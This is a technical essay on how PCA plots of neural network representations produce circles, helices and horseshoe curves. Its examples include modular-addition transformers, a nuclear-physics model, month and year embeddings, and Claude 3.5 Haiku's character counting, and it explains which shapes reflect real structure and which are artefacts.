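All three plots have an explained variance of 50%, so this number can't be used to distinguish them. If g is twice f, the Lissajous curve is the same parabola that PCA produces from a random walk, and the tokens a and p − a land on the same point. For example, with p = 53 and f = 1, tokens 13 and 40 overlap in the plot, although they are almost opposite each other on the first circle.

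In real networks the eigenvalues are only nearly equal, but the components still mix. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a trained network with two main frequencies, 10 and 19, and 99.5% of the variance in four dimensions, a total that doesn't depend on how PCA rotates the axes within them. In *BRo-JEPA* (2026), a PCA plot of a network that learned steps modulo 10 with several frequencies shows digits five steps apart, such as 0 and 5, close together. Even frequencies give such digits the same angle, but odd frequencies put them on opposite sides of the circle, so they remain separate in the full space.

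Mixing may also have lowered Zhong and colleagues' count of circular networks. They classed a network as circular if its first four components were almost pure waves, scoring at least 99.5% on average. Only 34% of their one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones passed. A component that mixes two frequencies at an angle θ scores cos²θ, so a network with perfect circles fails if all four components are rotated by slightly more than four degrees. McCracken and colleagues likewise attribute non-circular and Lissajous-like plots to components that come from different frequencies.

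Some networks do learn other shapes. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) gave networks only two embedding dimensions, so the embeddings could be plotted without PCA. Between 0 and 18 of 100 networks formed circles, depending on the weight decay. Many of the others formed grids, often imperfect ones. A network with a circle used the Pizza algorithm.

### Two public runs with four circles each

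575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides two complete training runs of a one-layer transformer, with a checkpoint every 100 epochs.

| | p = 53 | p = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1,404 of 2,809 | 3,830 of 12,769 |
| Checkpoints | 200 | 400 |
| Training accuracy passes 99% | Epoch 93 | Epoch 136 |
| Test accuracy passes 90% | Epoch 1,637 | Epoch 10,017 |
| Learned frequencies | 2, 20, 25, 9 | 21, 44, 34, 26 |
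| Variance per frequency | 19–26% | 17–27% |
| Variance on PC1 and PC2 | 29% | 30% |

Both networks ended with perfect test accuracy. But for the smaller run, 575-lab found that plots of PC1 against PC2 looked the same at initialization, during memorization and at the end, and none showed a circle. In both runs, PC1 and PC2 together accounted for more variance than the strongest single frequency, so their plane can't represent only one frequency.

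The p = 53 run is modelled on the experiment in which Liu and colleagues saw a circle. It doesn't show that their circle was an artefact, because the set-ups differ. They used 256 embedding dimensions and no weight decay on the embeddings, while 575-lab used 128 dimensions and weight decay on all weights. One frequency may have dominated in the earlier network.

### Projecting onto each frequency's own plane

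The circles become visible if each frequency gets its own plot:

1. For a frequency f, add up all the embeddings weighted by a cosine, c = Σₐ cos(2πfa/p) E_a, and again weighted by a sine, s = Σₐ sin(2πfa/p) E_a.
2. Calculate ‖c‖² + ‖s‖², which measures the strength of the frequency. Repeat this for every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 and keep the strongest.
3. For each of these, project the embeddings onto the plane that contains c and s.

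In both runs, this gave a clear circle for each of the four frequencies. To measure how clear the circles were, 575-lab calculated their purity, the share of the variation within the plane that has the chosen frequency. Purity was 98.7 to 99.3% for p = 53 and 97.6 to 99.6% for p = 113.

A high purity should be compared with a baseline, because this method picks the plane that favours the chosen frequency. 575-lab puts the baseline at about 50%. For random embeddings with d dimensions and p tokens, I calculate a baseline of roughly d / (d + p), which is 53% for the larger run and 71% for the smaller one. With 256 dimensions and 53 tokens it would be 83%, so even random embeddings could look somewhat circular. Shuffling which number each token represents and repeating the procedure would give a baseline for a particular network.

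The checkpoints of the larger run show that the circles formed one after another:

| Frequency | Purity passes 90% | Variance at epoch 1,000 | Variance when test accuracy jumps | Final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Epoch 4,100 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| 21 | Epoch 8,400 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| 44 | Epoch 9,600 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| 26 | Epoch 10,300 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% |

The first circle was clear almost 6,000 epochs before test accuracy passed 90%. After epoch 15,000, neither the purities nor the shares of variance changed beyond noise. Early in training, the purity of all four planes had dropped below 50%, to 35.9% for frequency 44. 575-lab concludes that training first disordered these planes. The embeddings may instead have come to occupy fewer directions, which lowers the baseline even if the planes don't change.

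The method requires researchers to suspect a periodic structure already and to know the order of the tokens. Both conditions hold in modular addition, and with 56 possible frequencies researchers can try them all. An ordinary vocabulary has no such order. Researchers who follow only the final frequencies back through training also miss temporary ones. In the larger run, frequency 25 rose to 7% of the variance at epoch 12,000 and then almost disappeared. The restricted and excluded losses have the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such measures usually come from an analysis of the finished network.

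Persistent homology can test for a circle when the frequencies are unknown. It connects points that lie within a certain distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and records which loops last longest. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) applied it to the full space to check that the loops in its PCA plots were not artefacts, and found a persistent loop from the transition to generalization onwards. The method may work less well with several frequencies. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes embeddings of this kind as a closed helix, and parts of a helix that are far apart along the curve can be close in space. If the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues had equal strength, the nearest neighbours of 0 would be 16 and 97, with a cosine of 0.52, followed by 22 and 91, with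 0.48, so no single loop would stand out.

### Different frequencies in similarity matrices

575-lab had trained another p = 113 network with the same settings, data and seed. It learned the same four frequencies, plus frequency 6. 575-lab attributes the extra frequency to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor that grew over 40,000 steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that the random initial weights decide which frequencies a network adopts. This fits the four shared frequencies but not frequency 6.

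These differences affect CKA and other comparisons of item-by-item matrices. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so two networks with no frequencies in common have a CKA of 0 between their embedding tables, even if they use the same algorithm. A Clock network and a Pizza network with the same circles have a CKA of 1. For the two runs with the same seed, CKA would be about 0.89 if all their circles were the same size. McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem by renumbering the tokens separately for each frequency so that every circle has frequency 1. This makes circles of different frequencies directly comparable.

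### A random walk around a ring of ten tokens

A network can also learn a ring without doing arithmetic. In *Bigram 1* (January 2026), Ziming Liu trained a small transformer on random walks around a ring of ten tokens. From token 5, for example, the walk goes to 4 or 6 with equal probability. The best possible perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens, is therefore 2.

Two embedding dimensions seem enough for a ring, but the perplexity stayed at about 3 with two dimensions. It reached 2 with four dimensions, even for rings of 100 or 1,000 tokens, though Liu found the resulting embeddings hard to read.

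The geometry suggests why two dimensions were too few. The model scores each possible next token with a linear function of that token's embedding. If the tokens lie on a circle in ring order, any linear function that gives 4 and 6 equal scores, higher than those of the tokens beyond them, gives 5 an even higher score because 5 lies further out, so the model can't single out 4 and 6. In principle, one extra dimension would be enough, with +1 for even tokens and −1 for odd ones, because every step on a ring of ten goes between an even token and an odd one. If this dimension had the most variance, PC1 would separate even from odd tokens, and a plot of PC1 and PC2 would show two rows instead of a ring.

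A ring with an odd number of tokens should need only two dimensions. With nine tokens, each step around the ring can be a turn of 160 degrees. Both neighbours of a token then lie almost opposite it, so a linear function can give them higher scores than all the other tokens. Liu reports only even rings, so this prediction is untested.

Liu also trained a model on walks that always move one step to the right. Two dimensions were then enough for a perfect score, and the model learned one of many equally good layouts, depending on its initial weights. One such layout is a circle in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each step is a turn of 36 degrees. A turn of 108 degrees works just as well but places 0 between 3 and 7, so a plot in which neighbouring numbers are far apart doesn't show that the model failed to learn the ring.

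## Curves and helices in the embeddings of ordered items

Remainders modulo p wrap around, so a circle suits them. Years, sizes and positions in a text are also ordered, but they have a first and a last item. If a network represents neighbouring items similarly, their PCA plot will usually still be curved, and will sometimes look like most of a circle. For this curve to appear, it is enough that the similarity of two items depends mainly on how far apart they are in the order.

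### Six items on a line

Suppose a network has eight units, and each of six ordered items activates three neighbouring ones:

| Item | Activations |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) |
| E | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) |
| F | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1) |

The dot product of an item with itself is 6. It is 4 with a direct neighbour, 1 with an item two places away and 0 with anything further off. The items have no property except their place in the order. PCA gives them these coordinates:

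| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | −1.49 | −1.65 | −0.72 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 50% |
| PC2 | 1.25 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 32% |

PC1 is roughly half a wave and PC2 roughly a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a U whose ends curl inwards, which statisticians call a horseshoe.

Readers can mistake PC2 in the horseshoe for a second property that separates extreme items from average ones. They can also think the two ends are related, because A is closer to F (2.98) than to D (3.44) in the plot. In the full space, A is √12, or about 3.46, from both. PC1 even puts the last two items at each end in the wrong order.

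The path curves in the eight-dimensional space, not just in the plot. If the points were evenly spaced on a straight line, A would be twice as far from C as from B, but it is 3.16 from C and 2 from B. But inferring a second property from the curve is an error.

Waves appear because they keep their shape when multiplied by a table of this kind. For an item j away from the ends, with a wave that advances by an angle θ per item,

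6 cos θj + 4[cos θ(j − 1) + cos θ(j + 1)] + cos θ(j − 2) + cos θ(j + 2) = (6 + 8 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) cos θj

The factor in front of cos θj is largest for slow waves, so the leading components are slow waves. PCA of a random walk gives cosines for a similar reason.

### The same items on a ring

If the order wraps around, as months do, six units are enough. A becomes (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), F becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2), and their dot product rises from 0 to 4. The ring has no ends, so the equation holds for every item if θ is a multiple of 60 degrees. The factor is 9 at 60 degrees, 1 at 120 and 0 at 180. A sine wave also works, with the same factor as the cosine wave, so 9 and 1 each occur twice.

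| Eigenvalue of | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ring | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This gives a quick first diagnostic. Eigenvalues in equal pairs suggest a ring, and eigenvalues that fall one by one suggest a line.

Shapes other than rings can also have equal or nearly equal first two eigenvalues. If the line had 100 items with the same overlaps, its first two eigenvalues would differ by less than 1%, because each item would resemble only a tiny fraction of the others. Places on a square map produce an equal pair, with one component for north–south and one for east–west. Real rings are never perfectly even, so their first two eigenvalues are only approximately equal.

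The number of waves in each component also distinguishes a ring from a line. On a ring, PC1 and PC2 go through the same number of waves, while on a line PC2 goes through about twice as many as PC1. A more direct check, which needs no PCA, is the similarity of the first and last items in the item-by-item matrix. In the example, it is 0 on the line and 4 on the ring.

### Votes, genes and brain recordings

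Researchers in other fields found these curves long before anyone plotted the internal representations of language models. In 2008, Persi Diaconis, Sharad Goel and Susan Holmes studied 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, the equivalent of PCA for a table of similarities, and the politicians appeared in horseshoes. They proved that a hidden order, such as a political spectrum, produces this shape when only the distances between close neighbours are informative. The six items meet this condition, since A is equally unlike D, E and F.

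Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues plotted principal components of human genetic data on maps and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, pointed out that such waves arise whenever people who live close together are genetically more similar, even without any particular migration. The maps were therefore weak evidence for the migrations, though the migrations may still have happened. To try to remove the effect, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data*, combined PCA with a statistical model of how similarity declines with distance, so that the components would describe the variation that distance doesn't explain.

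In neuroscience the items are usually moments in time. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) named the problem and traced wave-shaped components to two common properties of data that contain no oscillation. One is smoothness. If activity changes slowly, nearby moments are similar and the argument above applies.

The other cause is shifts. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) works through a simple case. Every neuron i responds with the same bump z(t), scaled by aᵢ, but at a slightly different time τᵢ. For small shifts,

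aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

PCA therefore finds a second pattern, the slope z′, which rises above zero and then dips below it. Larger shifts add the second derivative, which changes direction one more time than the slope does. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although there is only one bump. The six-item example has both causes, because each unit's response is a smooth bump along the order and the units differ mainly in the bump's position.

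In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) show that very different datasets can have identical principal components. Their three examples are an oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and points that trace a dinosaur. They recommend methods whose assumptions fit the data better, such as ones that don't require components to be at right angles. But they also warn that more flexible methods produce structure that isn't in the data. For example, a method that neuroscientists designed to find rotations has found them in data without any.

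Changing the method therefore doesn't remove the need to test for phantom oscillations. Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation fails to detect them and proposed other procedures. Cross-validation fails because the held-out data are as smooth as the rest and give the same waves. Shuffling doesn't work either, because it destroys the smoothness that produces the waves, as it does with checkpoints.

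A fairer null model for embeddings keeps the smoothness and removes everything else:

1. Average the item-by-item similarities over all pairs with the same separation.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these averages.
3. Build an artificial matrix from the curve and run PCA on it.

Whatever shape this matrix also produces needs no explanation beyond the order of the items.

### A network trained on atomic nuclei

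In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) found a helix in a network's embeddings, but phantom oscillations were a serious objection to the study. They trained small transformers to predict properties of atomic nuclei and asked whether physicists could learn something from the result. The data covered 3,363 nuclei, with 1 to 118 protons (Z) and 0 to 178 neutrons (N). The main target was the binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. Other targets included the nucleus's radius and the energy needed to remove one neutron or proton.

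The input has one token for Z, one for N and one for the property to predict. As in modular addition, nothing in the input shows the order of the numbers. The main model had two layers with 2,048 dimensions and the constant attention that Zhong and colleagues used. Kitouni and colleagues report that ordinary attention led to a qualitatively different solution, but they focused on constant attention because its embeddings were easier to interpret.

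After training, PC1 of the embeddings put the numbers roughly in order. In the first three components, the numbers increased along a helix. PC3 also separated even proton numbers from odd ones.

Physicists have a formula that makes sense of much of this. With A = N + Z, the semi-empirical mass formula estimates the binding energy as

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

The terms stand for the volume of the nucleus, its surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, the energy penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and a pairing term δ. The pairing term is positive if N and Z are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero otherwise.

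For a fixed N, the energy therefore follows a rising trend plus an arch. One value of Z gives the most stable nucleus, and stability decreases smoothly on both sides of it. A helix can represent both the trend, through position along its axis, and the arch, through position around the axis. Kitouni and colleagues also trained networks on values from the formula instead of the measured ones, and these networks learned a cleaner helix.

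### How well the helix survives the objection

Kitouni and colleagues raise the phantom-oscillation problem themselves and offer two replies. The first is that the leading components account for most of the network's performance. When the researchers set all but the first few components to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network, the predictions were nearly as good.

This shows that the network uses these directions, so they aren't noise. But phantom waves aren't noise either, so the objection still stands. In the six-item example, PC1 and PC2 hold 82% of the variance. A network that read the items' order from them would also keep much of its performance without the other three components, so the test would give the same result for a plain line.

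Their other reply is that the components have richer structure than phantom oscillations would. This is convincing for the even–odd split. Alternation between even and odd is the fastest possible wave over the whole numbers, and in smooth data the slowest waves come first. On the ring of six items, the alternating wave had an eigenvalue of 0. Smoothness therefore can't explain why it ranks third among the components.

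The split also shows up in a measure that doesn't depend on choosing components:

R = 2 d(even, odd) / (d(even, even) + d(odd, odd))

Here d is the average distance between embeddings from the two groups. R is about 1 if parity doesn't matter and grows as the groups separate. Representing parity should help the network predict the pairing term, and the split was strongest in networks trained on the energies needed to remove particles, which depend heavily on pairing.

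The evidence for the helix is more mixed. Kitouni and colleagues note that phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component. A three-dimensional plot of components with half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves looks like a twisted ribbon. In a true helix, two components have the same frequency, are a quarter of a turn apart, and therefore have similar variance. Comparing the frequencies and eigenvalues of PC2 and PC3 would be a simple test, but Kitouni and colleagues instead fitted a helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, with N from 40 to 120 and Z from 25 to 80. Because they selected that part for its shape, a good fit is weak evidence for a helix.

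Kitouni and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which they changed the fitted helix and fed the altered embeddings back into the network. The predictions changed in orderly ways. Stretching the axis shifted them by a nearly constant amount, as a larger volume term would. Increasing the radius made the arch steeper, as a larger penalty for unequal numbers would. Doubling the number of turns produced a repeating series of arches. The network evidently uses the position around the helix as well as along it, which a PCA plot alone could not establish. Kitouni and colleagues still describe their account of the mechanism as incomplete.

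Networks trained on several different properties embedded numbers at least partly in order, but the helix appeared only when binding energy was among the targets. If PCA produced a helix from any ordered set of numbers, the other networks should have shown one too.

Weight decay also affects the shape of the curve. Without it, the neutron embeddings formed a continuous curve but no helix, and the network predicted new nuclei about as well. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours curves that wind around zero because these keep the embeddings short while leaving enough distance between numbers. The order along the curve seems to come from the data, and the coiling partly from weight decay. If one architecture produces a helix and another a simple curve, the difference could therefore come from weight decay rather than architecture.

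### Order, parity and generalization

Kitouni and colleagues also tested whether structure in the embeddings is associated with good predictions for new nuclei. They trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the data, with three seeds at each level. All the networks fitted their training data closely. Those with lower error on held-out nuclei had a stronger even–odd split and higher "orderedness", the share of consecutive numbers that appear in the right order along PC1.

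The amount of training data could explain this result without a direct link between the structure of the embeddings and prediction accuracy. A network trained on more nuclei has more chances to learn both the order and the pairing effect, and it also predicts better. Comparing networks trained on the same share of the data would separate the two explanations.

Orderedness also has a weakness, because it works only if the items on a line stay in order along PC1. The six items are perfectly ordered, but the horseshoe they form curls inwards, so only three of the five steps between consecutive items go in the right direction along PC1.

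The link to physics is clearest in the last hidden layer, which the network converts into its prediction with a weighted sum. Kitouni and colleagues treated each of this layer's principal components as a function of N and Z, and used cosine similarity to compare it with terms from physical theories. PC1 resembled the volume term. PC7 alternated between even and odd, like the pairing term. PC5 had a staircase pattern that resembled a correction from the nuclear shell model, in which nuclei are unusually stable if N or Z is a "magic number" such as 28, 50 or 82.

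The staircase is hard to explain as a phantom oscillation, since nothing would make a smooth wave break at these numbers. The main weakness is the selection of matches, because with many components and about a dozen terms to choose from, some pairs will look alike by chance. Kitouni and colleagues give no baseline for how good the best chance match would be. The network also learned to predict energies that contain these effects, so its last layer had to represent them in some combination. It is more informative that several of them ended up mostly in separate components.

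### Curves predicted from word counts

In language models, researchers have gone further and predicted the curves before looking at the network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur close together. Their normalized co-occurrence is

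Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

It is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec, a simple method that learns one vector per word, learns vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce M. M is then the item-by-item matrix, which is enough to determine the PCA coordinates. So if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the months must form a ring. Years must form an open curve, for the same reason the six items do.

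Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two words. For similarity exp(−distance/σ), they derived the variance of each component:

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)

where kₙ is the frequency of the wave. On a ring the frequencies come in pairs, and on a line they don't. If the order has length 2 and σ is 1, the formula gives these relative variances:

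| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line (years) | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Ring (months) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

As σ grows, the waves on the line become the cosines of the random walk.

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted words in 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, estimated σ from the counts, and compared the predicted curves with word embeddings and with activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Months formed a circle in both, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open loop. The word embeddings of the years also traced the predicted Lissajous curves when plotted on other pairs of components. The theory predicted the shapes and relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size. The curves have small kinks at the two world wars, which fit the explanation because those years appear so often in Wikipedia that distance in time no longer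 determines the counts. The explanation also applies to the ripples in other ordered representations, such as the curve that represents position in a line of text in a Claude model.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The first four eigenvalues fell into two approximate pairs. The average co-occurrence for each separation between months explained 87% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The embeddings matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after the month names were shuffled.

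Their theory also extends the diagnostic beyond lines and rings. For items on a sphere, such as stars in the sky, the equal eigenvalues should come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. Five of seven language models had activations with components in this order.

### Where the architecture could still show

The circle of months in word embeddings reflects the whole vocabulary's statistics rather than a few pairs of words. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrences between months to their chance level, so that nothing in the table linked one month to another directly. With 1,000 embedding dimensions, the circle survived almost unchanged because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and enough such words can reconstruct the order of the months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to do this, while the number words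 from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

For word embeddings, the theory is close to a full explanation, because the counts determine what the method learns. For language models, the evidence is that the theory's predictions match the activations. A stronger test would be to train a language model on text with seasonal patterns altered throughout and see whether the circle changes accordingly.

Karkada and colleagues conclude that the geometry is largely independent of architecture. Their evidence is that word2vec-style vectors and a transformer's representations are similar, though the two models have little in common besides the text. The finding that recurrent networks, transformers and word embeddings all learn similar periodic components for numbers also supports this conclusion. But Karkada and colleagues tested only one language model, Gemma 2 2B, on months and years, and the other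 large model, which they tested on US states, comes from the same family.

If the explanation is right, the curves are real, and models may well use them, but finding the same circle of months in two networks says little about how similar the networks are. Both learned from text with the same seasons. Differences between architectures have to be sought in the departures from the predicted curve, and Gemma has several:

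- It reads years digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more similar than their distance in time predicts.
- The leading component of its representations of US states separated names with two tokens, such as "West Virginia", from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of their maps.
- "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma it starts off the circle too, but if the prompt makes clear that it is a month, it moves towards its proper place from layer to layer.

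The first two come from how Gemma splits text into tokens. Only the third requires a network that can use context, which word2vec cannot do.

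## How a Claude model represents its position in a line of text

Karkada and colleagues explained the curves for months and years by how often words occur near each other. This can't explain a curve for a quantity that never appears in the text, such as the number of characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curve for this quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, and then tested whether the model uses the curve.

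### The task

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To continue such text correctly, a model has to break the line when the next word doesn't fit. But the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't show the line's width or the length of a word.

One of the test prompts has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line is 42 characters long and ends with "also called". Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so a line break should come first. The model therefore needs the current character count, the line width and the length of the word it is about to write.

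For the main measurements, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### One average for each count

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 2 and averaged it over all tokens with the same character count. This gave 150 vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. Averaging removes most of the variation from other differences between tokens, such as their meaning.

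In a PCA of the 150 averages, six components captured 95% of the variance. The counts followed a curve resembling a helix on the first three components and a more complicated twist on the next three.

Neither result is strong evidence of a special structure. The 95% covers only differences between the averages, not the activations of single tokens, and the formula for a random walk already gives 91% for six components. The waves alone are also inconclusive, because PCA produces horseshoes and phantom oscillations from any smoothly ordered quantity.

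A linear function of the activations predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Counts that lie on a curve can give the same result as counts on a straight line if the curve keeps advancing in one direction, so this measurement alone could lead a reader to mistake a curve for a line.

### Ringing

The cosine similarity between two averages is high when their counts are close, negative when the counts are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing.

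They explain this as a compromise between telling 150 counts apart and using few dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would become very long or neighbouring counts would lie too close together. Normalization between layers makes this worse because it removes most differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but use 150 dimensions.

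A small calculation shows how ringing follows from the compromise. Suppose ten positions on a ring should each have a cosine of 0.5 with their direct neighbours and 0 with all the others. This takes nine dimensions. Keeping only the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix gives the closest match that five dimensions allow:

| Places apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
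| Desired cosine | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine in five dimensions | 1 | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The central peak becomes wider, and the cosines fall below zero, then rise again on the far side of the ring. Gurnee and colleagues did the same calculation for a larger ring and call the rippled curve optimal in this sense.

The researchers also built a simple physical model, which uses no eigenvectors, of 100 points ordered in a ring on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. When the points settled, they formed a rippled curve, and their similarity matrix showed two bands of ringing. On a three-dimensional sphere, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had seen in PCA plots of colours, dates and years.

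Both arguments assume that certain positions should have similar representations. Ringing is a good way to produce those similarities, but neither argument shows that training requires the model to produce them. The first calculation is also equivalent to PCA, so ringing in a PCA projection would not be evidence for the packing argument.

The ringing is more informative than the waves, however, because Gurnee and colleagues found it in the cosines between the vectors themselves. In a random walk, the dot products between centred positions fall steadily with distance in time and do not become positive again after turning negative. Ringing therefore suggests that the model itself, rather than the plot, fits the counts into few dimensions. The ringing also grew stronger over the first layers as the central peak narrowed, which agrees with the physical model.

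### Attention heads that compare count and width

The best evidence that the model uses the curve comes from its attention heads. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one weight matrix and an earlier token's vector by another. The dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. A line-break token's vector represents the width of the line it ends, so a head can compare that width with the current count.

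Gurnee and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize each count and each width, which gave them one direction per value. Gurnee and colleagues then compared the two sets of directions before and after applying a head's weights:

| Where they compared the directions | Cosine between count and width |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Highest when count and width are equal, but only about 0.25 |
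| After the weights of a "boundary head" | Highest when the count is slightly below the width, at about 1 |
| After the weights of a random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern |

The boundary head rotates one curve against the other so that they match at a set offset. On a single circle, this is easy to write down. If count i lies at angle wi and width k at angle wk, rotating the counts by wε gives a dot product of

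cos(w(k − i − ε))

The dot product is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. It could not have this peak if counts and widths each lay on a straight line through the origin. A linear map could then only rescale them, so the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

The rotation is also evidence about the curve's shape. A linear map can slide a curve exactly along itself if the curve is made of paired sine and cosine waves, as a true helix is, but not if it bends in an arbitrary way. A random walk produces unpaired cosines, so a linear map can slide its curve only approximately. Gurnee and colleagues found that sine and cosine waves explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, so the count curve is close to the paired form.

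A single boundary head can't reliably distinguish how many characters are left in the line. The first head examined gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads have different offsets, and their outputs vary most where the first head's output varies little. The heads' summed output follows an evenly spaced curve, and two components capture 92% of its variance.

### Changing the count inside the model

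If the six-dimensional subspace holds the count, removing it should affect line breaks and little else. Gurnee and colleagues set leading components of the averages to zero in one early layer. The loss rose a lot when the next token was a line break and hardly at all otherwise. Removing the same number of random directions had little effect, but this is less convincing than the contrast between line breaks and other tokens, because a few random directions hold very little of the variance.

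In a second intervention, the researchers replaced the character count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both interventions gave similar results on the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters left.

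These interventions show that the subspace matters but don't show whether its bends do, because swapping one average for another changes the straight and curved parts of the position together. A more specific test would move the activation to the midpoint of the straight line between the averages for 20 and 100 characters. The model should then behave as if the count were about 60 if only the overall direction matters, but if it uses the curve, the midpoint may not correspond to any count. Kitouni and colleagues came closer to this test by changing the radius and number of turns of their helix. For Claude, the evidence that the bends matter comes mainly from the boundary heads.

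The account of the mechanism also led to a successful prediction about ordinary inputs. Some heads that help with counting attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect came mostly from code. Strings that diverted the heads more also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

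### Agreement with a dictionary of features

The researchers had first noticed the counts through a crosscoder, here a dictionary of 10 million features for this one model. Ten features rose and fell smoothly as the character count increased. One, for example, responded to about 35 to 55 characters, and another to about 45 to 65. Vectors rebuilt from these ten features alone followed the PCA curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Dictionaries of other sizes had features with similar ranges.

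A crosscoder isn't trained to find perpendicular directions of greatest variance, so this agreement can't be an artifact of PCA. But both methods describe the same activations, and the researchers chose the ten features because they varied with the count. The agreement is evidence that the curve exists, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

The features' ranges widen as the count grows, so the model represents high counts less precisely. A smooth order alone doesn't explain this widening, because a null model in which similarity depends only on the difference between two counts would not produce it.

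### The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

GPT-2 has a similar-looking curve, with less evidence for it. The model learns one vector for each of 1,024 positions in a text and adds it to the token's own vector, so it is given each token's position, whereas Claude has to work out the character count. Adam Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three components explain about 90% of the variance in the smallest GPT-2's position vectors, and that the positions form a helix when plotted on those components. Eight of nine GPT-2 models had a clear helix. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, also report a helical structure.

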